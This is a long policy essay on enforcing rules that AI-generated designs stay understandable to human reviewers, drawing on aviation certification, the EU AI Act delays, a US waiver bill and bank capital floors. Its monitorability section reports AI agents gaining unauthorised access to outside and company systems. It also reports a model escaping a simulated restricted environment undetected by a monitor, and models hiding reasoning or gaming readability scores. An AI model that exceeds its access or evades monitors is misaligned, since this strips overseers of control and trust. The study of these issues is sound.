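A wing that breaks at 1.45 times its limit load clearly fails a requirement of 1.5. The Changed Product Rule leaves much more room for interpretation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had not clearly defined when a change "affects" another part or when compliance "materially" improves safety, and that FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule. Boeing and Airbus also had to meet the same wing-strength factor, so complying put neither at a disadvantage to the other, and either would have noticed if its rival had received an exception.

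Cost explains some of the difference. Thirty kilograms is almost nothing on an aircraft that can weigh more than 500 tonnes at take-off, whereas a new alerting system would have required redesigning much of the 737's flight deck. But a lower safety factor for everyone would save far more weight, and the industry has not obtained one in nearly a century.

A strength test also shows more about a wing than any single test could show about MCAS. Engineers can calculate how a wing bends as the load increases, so a wing that holds at 1.5 times the highest expected load will also hold at 1.2 times. Pilots are less predictable, and someone who copes with one alarm may not cope with five. A small sensor fault can also have enormous consequences. The panel warned that methods suited to analysing the aircraft alone may not be enough when the crew is included.

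In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers recorded this several times in internal documents but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. FAA guidance allowed them to assume that a pilot would act immediately. If a regulation had said that pilots must be able to recover after a delay of, say, 15 seconds, Boeing would have had to treat the simulator result as a failed test, as Airbus did with its broken wing.

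A regulator could set a similar pass mark for understanding, such as requiring reviewers to predict correctly, nine times out of ten, what removing a part of a design would do. A company would find this harder to argue away than a general duty to make its designs understandable, though it could train its generator to produce designs that do well on the test.

Even a fixed number leaves some room for judgement. Engineers have to estimate the limit load that the factor of 1.5 multiplies, and some modern airliners use software that moves the control surfaces to reduce the load on the wings in gusts. If the software cuts the limit load by 10%, a wing that is 10% weaker can still pass. Its safety then depends partly on whether the software works, and the FAA got that kind of question wrong on the 737 MAX.

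### When regulators check each other

Before the crashes, aviation authorities relied heavily on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country. That regulator examined the whole design, and the others checked selected points before accepting its certificate. This avoided much duplicated work, but it meant that most of the world's passengers depended on the FAA's judgement of Boeing.

That reliance weakened within days of the second crash. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and Europe followed a day later. The FAA was the last to act, on 13 March. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy.

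The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then reviewed the repaired aircraft itself and let it fly in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Europe and Canada allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA had not done. EASA also pressed Boeing for a third source of data on the wing's angle. The conditions Congress set in December 2022 addressed both concerns, so foreign regulators helped raise the standard for American aircraft. Chinese airlines did not resume 737 MAX flights until January 2023. EASA's director at the time said the agency would do more of its own reviews of American designs.

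A second regulator is useful only if it does its own analysis. If it accepts the first one's findings, it will repeat the same mistakes, much as two reactor channels fail together when they run the same program. Independent review is slower and more expensive, and states can use it as a pretext for protectionism. EASA also oversees Airbus, which gains when Boeing is delayed, though EASA's demands on the 737 MAX had sound engineering reasons.

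The same arrangement could help keep a rule requiring inspectable designs in force even if a government wanted to favour its own firms. A waiver at home would be worth much less if other large markets insisted on examining designs themselves. But EASA could challenge the FAA because Europe builds airliners and has engineers who understand them. For the most advanced chips and AI-generated software, few countries without leading developers may have enough qualified reviewers to do the same.

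## AI rules so far: delayed EU duties and readable model reasoning

Rules for AI are much newer than the decades-old rules for tankers, reactors and airliners, but one law and one voluntary practice already aim at something like inspectability. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document certain AI systems and make their output interpretable, though in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties days before the first of them would have applied. Some AI companies also try to keep the text in which their models reason readable, because it helps them notice misbehaviour, but keeping it readable is getting harder as models improve.

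### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI that works as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Three of its articles resemble an inspectable-design rule:

- Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation before selling a system and to keep it up to date. The file must describe the system's general logic and the main design choices, with the reasons for them.
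- Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it.

A program that ranks job applicants would fall under all three duties. Its developer would have to record what the program optimises and why, a recruiter would have to be able to tell what a score of 62 means, and someone would need the power to ignore that score. These duties are milder than a requirement that reviewers understand the whole design, because nobody would necessarily have to know why the program's neural network gave one applicant 62 and another 70.

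The Act's duties also depend on what a system is for. A generator that designs turbine foundations or radio filters would usually not count as high-risk, even if its designs could kill someone. The Act's history is therefore evidence about whether duties to make AI systems inspectable survive commercial pressure, but only indirect evidence about limits on design generators.

### Six days before the deadline

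The main duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament and the member states settled the main compromises in May 2026, and the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives the new dates. Duties for stand-alone systems such as hiring software now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

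The main reason given for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Article 13 does not specify how transparent a system has to be. A standard would set requirements a company can test, such as which information must appear beside each score. Without one, two careful companies could interpret the article differently and both risk a fine. This is a respectable reason, since a regulator that enforced the duty anyway would partly be punishing companies for guessing wrong.

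Competition could also explain the delay. Cooley reports that industry and member states had complained about the pace of implementation, and companies benefit from 16 more months without these duties whether or not the standards are ready. But the Act covers anyone who sells AI systems into the EU, so it gives American and Chinese developers no obvious advantage over European ones inside Europe. Foreign competition would mainly hurt European developers selling elsewhere, and European employers or hospitals that got new tools later than those abroad.

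The dates alone can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict a delay. The other changes are more revealing:

| Change made in 2026 | Effect | Do missing standards explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk duties | Looser for 12 to 16 months | Yes |
| Most high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery | Possibly looser | No |
| Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI | Looser | No |
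| Simpler documentation for some mid-sized firms | Slightly looser | No |
| New ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent | Stricter | No |

The machinery change is the most relevant to design rules. Makers of AI-controlled machines could have faced both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the amendment leaves them mainly with the latter. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. If these cover documentation, interpretability and oversight, the amendment will only have removed duplicate rules. If they cover just physical safety, such as guards and emergency stops, it will have eroded the rules by dropping the duty to make a machine's output interpretable without replacing it.

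The staff-training change resembles a recent move by American officials to drop duties that depend on judgement from reactor rules. The Commission and the member states now have to support companies in training their staff. Cooley thinks the obligation is substantively unchanged but expects companies to need less evidence that they have met it. That would make the duty easier to neglect, which matters because Article 14 relies on overseers who understand what they are watching.

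For some systems, the delay could last well beyond December 2027. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring program that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Developers update AI products often, which should end many of these exemptions. But the rule also gives developers a reason to describe each update as minor, much as Boeing employees had a reason to present MCAS as part of an older system.

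Missing standards probably explain most of the delay. Legislators also rejected a Commission proposal to loosen the Act by letting companies stop registering systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause in regulation. Still, nothing equivalent replaces the high-risk duties during the delay, so the EU has temporarily weakened them even if missing standards are the main reason.

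A second postponement would be much stronger evidence about the effect of competition. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to readiness, but the final text fixes the dates. If the standards are finished by December 2027 and legislators delay again, they will need another reason. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same complaint as in 2026 and will probably win another delay.

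### A proposal for American waivers

In the United States, the competitive motive is explicit. On 10 September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reports that the committee held a hearing the same day on lowering regulatory hurdles to help American companies compete with China.

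Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, describe a bill that would have the White House's science and technology office run the programme. Companies could ask for a rule to be waived or modified while they tested an AI product or offered it temporarily. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, a waiver would last up to two years, and the holder could renew it for a total of up to ten. Applicants would have to explain the benefits, describe foreseeable risks and say how they would reduce them. They would also have to publicly disclose their participation and report any harm to regulators within 72 hours.

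Cruz said at the hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass", and its conditions have some value. Federal agencies wrote many of their rules before anyone used AI for the tasks those rules cover. A supervised trial can show whether an old requirement is still useful, as the special permits for thin-walled tank trucks did to a modest extent.

The condition about foreseeable risks is weak for unexplained designs, though, because an applicant can describe only failures that somebody has thought of. The 72-hour report would come after the harm. Ten years is a very long trial for a technology whose leading models change every few months. By the end, a product might have so many customers that no agency would want to withdraw it.

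As of May 2026, the latest action listed for the bill in Legisletter's *S. 2750* was its referral to Cruz's own committee on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) places it within a broader movement to remove constraints on AI, so a successor seems likely. There is no federal inspectable-design rule for the bill to waive, but if an agency adopted one, a programme like this would give companies a standing way around it.

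### Why people can read some AI reasoning

Advanced AI models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The company running the model can read it, or have a second AI read it and flag anything suspicious, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

A design generator's readable reasoning could serve as a designer's notebook, recording, for example, that it thickened a beam because an earlier version failed in a simulated storm. But readable reasoning does not guarantee an inspectable design. A model could reason in clear English and produce a chip that nobody understands. It could also arrive at a simple one-line scheduling rule through reasoning that nobody can read. Still, readable reasoning is the closest thing AI companies have to a voluntary rule that machine work should stay open to human readers.

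*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text reveals anything about a model's reasoning. A language model produces one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the computation passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only as text that the model then reads. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A calculation of 1,000 successive steps won't fit in one pass, so the model has to write down some intermediate results.

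People can usually understand these notes because the model learned to write from human text. On easier problems, models often write down their reasoning from habit rather than need. Misbehaviour that takes little thought may leave no trace in the text, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

The paper has about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They call readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity because ordinary development decisions could end it.

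If developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model only for its final answer, nothing in the reward keeps its reasoning in plain English, and with enough training the reasoning may drift into something only the model can use. Rewarding the reasoning itself can be worse, because a model trained to write reasoning that looks harmless may learn to produce text that no longer reflects how it reaches its decisions. Developers who want the reasoning to stay informative therefore must not reward or penalize it, even when they dislike what it contains.

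New architectures could let models reason without writing anything down. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, describes looped models, which pass information through the same block of layers several times before producing text. If a block of 20 layers runs ten times, the model can take 200 successive steps before producing any text.

### What readable reasoning costs

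The looped design is tempting because it saves computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less. At those rates, a company that gave up looping to keep its models readable would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. The difference is probably smaller for a leading company, because a partly looped model gains less than a fully looped one and savings in a research study often shrink at commercial scale.

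OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compares large models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason at length. The smaller model can perform similarly and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing to answer each question. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". If the smaller model needed 1.5 times as much computing, for example, a company with a fixed number of machines could answer a third fewer questions. Few customers would notice that their provider had chosen the model that is easier to monitor, so competition gives the provider little reward for choosing it.

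Keeping a model's reasoning readable can have drawbacks besides computing expense. Korbak and colleagues think that some forms of training the reasoning directly might make a model considerably safer, so they advise against an unconditional commitment never to do it. Kahn points out that opaque reasoning also makes it harder for a rival to copy a model by training on its output, which gives companies another reason to prefer it.

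But companies also need readable reasoning for their own purposes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter note in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that the agents also gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems. Investigators worked out what had happened partly by reading the models' reasoning, and one of them thought the inquiry would have suffered badly without it, Gizmodo reports in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts restraint where a danger threatens the firms themselves, as this one clearly does.

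### What companies have promised

OpenAI has made the most detailed commitments. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company has tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning process since its first reasoning models. It hid the reasoning from users partly to keep to this rule, because once customers can see the text, the company soon faces pressure to make it look respectable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research.

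OpenAI's latest promise allows some loss of monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as saying it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to demonstrate that its models behave well. The quoted promise gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close OpenAI is to it. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a nonbinding *Issue Brief*, which presents readable reasoning as a partial answer to the problem that people can see a model's output but not how the model reached it.

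*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish on four indicators: whether a model's reasoning reads naturally, whether it reflects the model's real process, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. None of the three companies discloses all four.

The release of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, tested the company's commitments in September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and that its reasoning was less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. The Information, a technology publication, had reported that Astra used a looped design. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. The Stack adds that OpenAI was confident the architecture had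 not caused the decline in monitorability, which accompanied Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had not intended Astra to write less.

If OpenAI is right, it lost some of the readability its rule protects, even though it kept the rule. Pachocki's essay explains how this can happen without any manager deciding that readability is not worth keeping. Better training makes models smarter before they write anything and gives them more control over what they write. Their reasoning also increasingly mixes with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise, so the line between reasoning and output blurs.

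Competition still matters, though less directly than in the two-firm game. Pachocki writes that OpenAI pursues larger models, and now automated AI research, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. About a day after the essay was published, OpenAI announced that it was rolling out Astra to selected customers and would extend it to all paying subscribers within days.

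OpenAI could answer that it added equivalent safeguards. It extended its monitoring of Astra to all outside uses in which the model operates tools, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The drop may reflect better behaviour, but if the monitor relied partly on the model's written reasoning, less informative reasoning could itself have lowered the count. Korbak, who had joined OpenAI by then, wrote that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now". On this evidence, the new safeguards make up for only part of the loss.

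OpenAI followed some of the advice in the 2025 paper. It tested how readable Astra's reasoning was, published the unflattering result, and included an independent assessment by AISI. Korbak and colleagues also suggested that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if readability fell during training, but left that decision to the developer. Disclosure has held up better than readability so far, perhaps because developers give up less by disclosing.

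### The December 2026 findings

AISI then published a broader assessment, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

The clearest figures concern problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, says that Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about six minutes. The minutes measure difficulty, not the time the model took. A separate study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes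 on a wider set of tasks. The same researchers had earlier forecast about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so this ability may have arrived three years early.

Monitors that read only a model's actions can also miss escapes. AISI had models try to leave a simulated restricted environment while such a monitor was running. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI gives no estimate of how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

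AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI also expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that better basic training and some changes in architecture improve models' ability to reason without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on AI-written data can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI's earlier comparison of large and small models found that reinforcement learning did no meaningful harm to monitorability at the scale then used.

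This is stronger evidence of decline than anything in the EU case, but it shows a technical property fading rather than firms abandoning a rule. A rule requiring inspectable designs is less exposed to this kind of loss, because a regulator can refuse a design that reviewers can't follow, however the generator arrived at it, whereas nobody can yet require a model to need its written reasoning. Losing that reasoning would still make reviewers' work harder, because they would depend more on explanations that the generator wrote afterwards.

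### Whether companies could agree on a limit

The decline may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can train models to make their reasoning more informative, including models whose reasoning had already become less informative. Nobody knows yet whether the improvement survives further training for other purposes. If it does, a company could choose to pay for readable reasoning, and the two-firm game would apply more directly to that choice.

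Several people inside and outside the companies want a common standard for that reason. Kahn reports that some safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying its design and going further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that agreeing on shared bounds was in everyone's interest, "in order to avoid races to the bottom".

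A limit on unreadable reasoning needs a way to measure readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easily computed scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains what the reader needs). Any capable language model can do the grading. Companies could agree on a minimum score, which would be harder to reinterpret than a promise to keep reasoning readable. But a company could train a model to score well on both without making its reasoning more honest.

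The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027 that would operate without government oversight. Each company has good reason to want a limit that binds its rivals, but also to want that limit set just below the score of its own next model.

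## What enforcement would take

Without government backing, the companies' planned standards body could not fine a member or keep a product off the market. A regulator would need both powers to hold competing firms to an inspectable-design rule. It would also need a definition of "inspectable" that could survive a dispute with a company with a lot of money at stake.

### A test that two reviewers would apply alike

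The simplest test would be to ask experts whether they understand a design, but experts often disagree. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) presents a method for explaining the decisions of automatic controllers, such as those that run greenhouses. Seven experts, four of them control engineers, rated its explanations from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.26 for clarity and only 0.12 for technical accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

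*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that agreement between raters of AI-generated explanations was very low (alpha of about 0.01), and attributes this to experts applying stricter standards than other people. More than three-quarters of the ratings were within one point of each other, but a one-point difference could still decide whether a company's design passes or fails.

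Precise criteria and some training help reviewers agree a great deal more. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes three experts who spent an hour discussing the criteria and a few samples. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale, was 0.71. If two reviewers each pass 80% of designs, they would agree on 68% of designs by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²), on 72% with a kappa of 0.12, and on 91% with a kappa of 0.71.

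All these raters were judging whether an explanation was good. A regulator could avoid most of that judgement by checking whether engineers can use the explanation to predict what the design will do:

1. The developer submits the design file, a working simulation and an explanation of what each part does.
2. After that, the regulator picks 20 changes at random, such as removing a part, doubling a load or feeding in an unusual signal.
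3. Two engineers with no ties to the developer each get two days, without the generator's help, to write down what every change will do.
4. The regulator simulates the changes. The design passes if both engineers predicted at least 18 of the 20 results to within a stated margin.

An engineer who can predict 95% of changes will get at least 18 right about 92% of the time. One who can predict only 70%, from general experience of similar products, will do so about 4% of the time. Two good engineers will both pass an understandable design 85% of the time, so a developer whose design fails should get one retest with new reviewers and new questions. Unlimited retests would ruin the test, because a generator can produce thousands of slight variations on a design that nobody really understands, and about 1 in 800 would pass by luck even if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated.

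The reviewers have to be outsiders. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) warns that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped create. A developer's own engineers would also have the conflict of interest that Boeing's authorised representatives had.

The main weakness is in the questions, because changing one part at a time reveals little about how parts interact, and a simulation is accurate only for behaviour that somebody has modelled. A simulation of the 737 MAX that left out the pilots would not have shown the problem with MCAS. Two days may also be enough for a radio filter but not for a processor with billions of transistors. The regulator would have to test a large design block by block, but its strangest behaviour might come from the connections between blocks.

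### Records of how a design came about

A developer could let a generator search without limits, choose the best result and have another program redraw it in familiar parts. If outside engineers can then predict how the design behaves, the redrawing achieves the rule's purpose, and the regulator has little reason to object to the search. But the redrawn design might only look familiar. A filter might resemble a standard hairpin but get most of its performance from a few slightly misplaced edges, which a reviewer could easily mistake for rounding errors.

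Records of the search would help expose this by showing which candidates the generator tried and when the odd edges first appeared. The turbine-foundation generator from Zhejiang University already logs every step, so requiring such records is realistic.

A regulator can easily prevent a company from rewriting its log before an inspection. Each day the company would hand over a hash of its records, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The records stay secret until an inspector asks for them, and the company must then produce a file with the same hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes something similar for whole data centres. A gateway device would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. So far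 the device is only a schematic design.

An inspector could also rerun a logged search and see whether it produces the same design. Language models can produce different outputs for the same request, so the log would have to include the random choices behind each output.

Records don't help against a generator that the regulator doesn't know about. An engineer could run an unrestricted one on a rented computer abroad, memorise the useful trick and enter it into the approved generator as a sketch. Nothing in the log would look wrong, and only the people involved would know otherwise. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say that their success depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A two-person start-up is therefore hard to catch this way, while a large chip company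 would have to trust dozens of engineers to keep quiet.

### Checking a sample

Each test would take two engineers two days, so testing 10,000 designs a year would occupy about 180 engineers full time. That expense may be justified for products whose failure could kill many people. For most other products, the regulator would have to test a random sample.

If a share p of designs breaks the rule, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

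1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5% and n at 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rare breaches are much harder to find:

| Share of designs that break the rule | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every breach they look at. If they miss half, 20 checks have only a 40% chance of catching a firm that breaks the rule in 5% of its designs.

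To outweigh the gain of 4 in the two-firm game, a fine would have to exceed about 6 if the chance of detection is 64%, and about 22 if it is 18%.

Sampling is better at deterring breaches than at removing them. If a firm makes 10,000 designs a year and 500 break the rule, 20 checks will find one on average and leave 499 in use. When a check finds a breach, the firm should therefore have to pay for a wider search, just as the operator of an American reactor must examine similar parts after finding a cracked one. The regulator could also choose some designs because they perform suspiciously well, such as a filter that beats every published hairpin filter by 15%.

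A careful cheater would break the rule rarely, and only where doing so is most profitable. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that random sampling may not distinguish small violations of AI agreements from statistical noise. A chipmaker with one unexplained layout among a hundred ordinary ones might earn most of its extra profit from that layout, so the sample should give more weight to products with large sales.

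### Gates

A certificate from reviewers matters only if someone refuses to go ahead without it. For advanced chips, the factory could be the one to refuse. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines that print their finest features. The regulator could send TSMC the hash of each approved layout, and TSMC could compare it with the hash of the customer's file. This would take seconds, and nobody at the factory would have to understand the chip.

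Checks at the factory would have gaps. A radio filter doesn't need the most advanced process, so many older factories can make one. A matching hash shows only that the customer sent the approved file. To check the finished chip, an inspector would have to scan it and compare the layout with the code that describes the design. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Since the factories that matter most are in Taiwan, a regulator elsewhere would also need Taiwan's cooperation or leverage over TSMC.

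Buildings and bridges need permits, and their owners can't move them to a more lenient town. But a small town's building office might see one AI-generated bridge in ten years. It would have to rely on a national body's certificate and could do little more than confirm that the certificate existed.

Aircraft and many medical devices already need approval from a regulator who examines the design file, so the prediction test could become part of the application. Oversight is weakest after approval, because a company can change the product many times without anyone reviewing the whole again, as the 737 MAX showed. A regulator could require a complete retest once the changes since the last full test affected, say, a tenth of the parts.

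Insurers could refuse to cover losses from designs without a certificate, and a builder who can't get insurance usually can't get a loan either. But insurers would insist on a certificate only if unexplained designs proved more expensive to insure, which could take years to find out. The largest technology companies can also afford to cover their own losses.

For enforcement, app stores and cloud providers are the closest thing software has to a factory, because they could refuse to distribute or run an uncertified program. But a company with its own website and servers doesn't need them.

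### Waivers

Some valuable designs will fail the test, and a regulator that never granted waivers would soon face pressure to drop the rule. But waivers could become routine, so their terms matter as much as the test.

An applicant for an exemption should have to prove that no inspectable design would be adequate. It could run its generator again with the restriction on, using at least as much computing, and report the difference in performance. If the best inspectable pump uses 3% more electricity than the unexplained one, officials can discuss whether saving that electricity is worth the risk. American nuclear operators have to justify relief from requirements in much the same way, based on difficulties they have actually met. Few good measurements of the performance penalty exist today, and these applications would gradually supply more.

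The applicant controls that comparison, however, and might put little effort into the restricted search. A 60-day challenge period would help. Any rival or university could submit an inspectable design for the same specification, and the application would fail if one came within 1% of the unexplained design. Companies would dislike revealing their specifications, but they would be asking for a privilege their competitors don't have.

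A waiver should also expire, perhaps after two years, and any extension should require a new application. Senator Cruz's bill would allow up to ten years in total. A limit on the number of units may matter even more than the expiry date, because officials can let a waiver lapse when 5,000 pumps are in use but will hesitate when five million are. For the same reason, expiry should stop new sales and leave existing products alone unless they prove dangerous.

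Finally, the regulator should publish each waiver's reasons, conditions and end date, but not the design. Competitors could then apply for the same terms, which would reduce the waiver's advantage, and foreign regulators could decide whether to let the product in. Anyone could also count the waivers in force. If a third of new pumps needed one, the rule for pumps would be either wrong or no longer an effective limit, and officials should say so publicly. A legislature could still grant an exemption directly, as Congress did for the last two versions of the 737 MAX.

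### Capping the gain from opacity

Bank regulators have a similar problem with banks' own risk models, which outsiders can't easily check. They allow the models but have limited how much a bank can gain from using one. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses. The amount required depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. Banks can use standard weights set by the regulator or, with permission, calculate the total with their own models. A bank whose model gives a lower total can lend more with the same capital, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the total is low because the loans are safe or because the model understates their risk.

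In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, agreed on a limit known as the output floor. As ACCA's *UK's new Basel 3.1 capital accord* explains, a bank must use whichever is higher, the total from its approved methods or 72.5% of the total under the standard ones:

risk-weighted assets = max(M, 0.725 × S)

Here M is the total under the bank's models and S is the total under the standard weights. Suppose S is £100 billion, M is £60 billion and the bank must hold capital equal to 10% of the total. It would need £10 billion under the standard weights, £6 billion under its models without the floor, and £7.25 billion with the floor. The bank still benefits from using its models, but they can never cut the requirement by more than 27.5%.

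A regulator could treat unexplained designs in the same way. A company could sell a bracket that nobody understands, provided it contained at least a set share of the steel in the best inspectable bracket. The Basel floor of 72.5% would not affect a bracket that needs 20% less steel than the inspectable one, because that bracket still contains 80% as much. With a floor of 95%, the company could save only 5%, a quarter of the generator's saving, and the extra steel would provide some protection against whatever nobody had understood about the design. If profits rise in line with performance, the gain from leaving the rule in the two-firm game drops from 4 to 1, and a much smaller penalty would cancel it.

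A cap also gives companies less reason to hide unexplained designs, because they can sell them legally, so the regulator knows where those designs are. But because the designs do go into use, a cap is unsuitable where one failure could be catastrophic. It also does little for software, since slowing down an unexplained program would remove the reward for using it without making it safer. Bank regulators can compare a model's result with a published set of weights, whereas someone would have to work out the best inspectable bracket for each job.

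### What happened to the Basel floor

The Basel III reforms were not very expensive on average. The Basel Committee estimated that they would raise capital requirements by 2.1% for 84 large international banks, based on their position at the end of 2024 (*Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*). Even so, governments have repeatedly delayed or changed the reforms.

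The European Union put the 72.5% floor into law. EY's *Output floor* calls it one of the most controversial Basel proposals and notes that the EU applies it mainly to a banking group as a whole, so an individual subsidiary can fall below it. The EU began applying most of the reforms in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risk, first to 2026 and then to 2027.

In January 2025 Britain's bank regulator postponed the start of the whole Basel 3.1 package from January 2026 to January 2027, having already delayed it by six months. MNI's *BOE* (2025) reports that the regulator said it wanted to allow time for American plans to become clearer. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026) reports that the final rules keep the 2027 date but delay the requirements for banks' own models of trading risk until 2028. The regulator kept the date for full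 implementation, 1 January 2030, by shortening the transition.

The Bank of England's *PS1/26* defends the floor partly on the grounds that it creates a more level playing field among banks. But the British subsidiary of a foreign bank may not face a separate floor, because regulators expect its parent to apply one at home. Forvis Mazars' *Output Floor* points out that the subsidiary could then have an advantage over British banks if the parent's home country applies the floor differently.

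American agencies, whose plans Britain was waiting for, had proposed rules in 2023 that went beyond the Basel standard and would have significantly raised capital requirements. After a backlash, they withdrew those rules in March 2026 and proposed new ones. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), an official summary, says that the largest banks would calculate their requirements under one framework instead of two, dropping the one built on their own models. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) adds that banks could still use models for trading risk.

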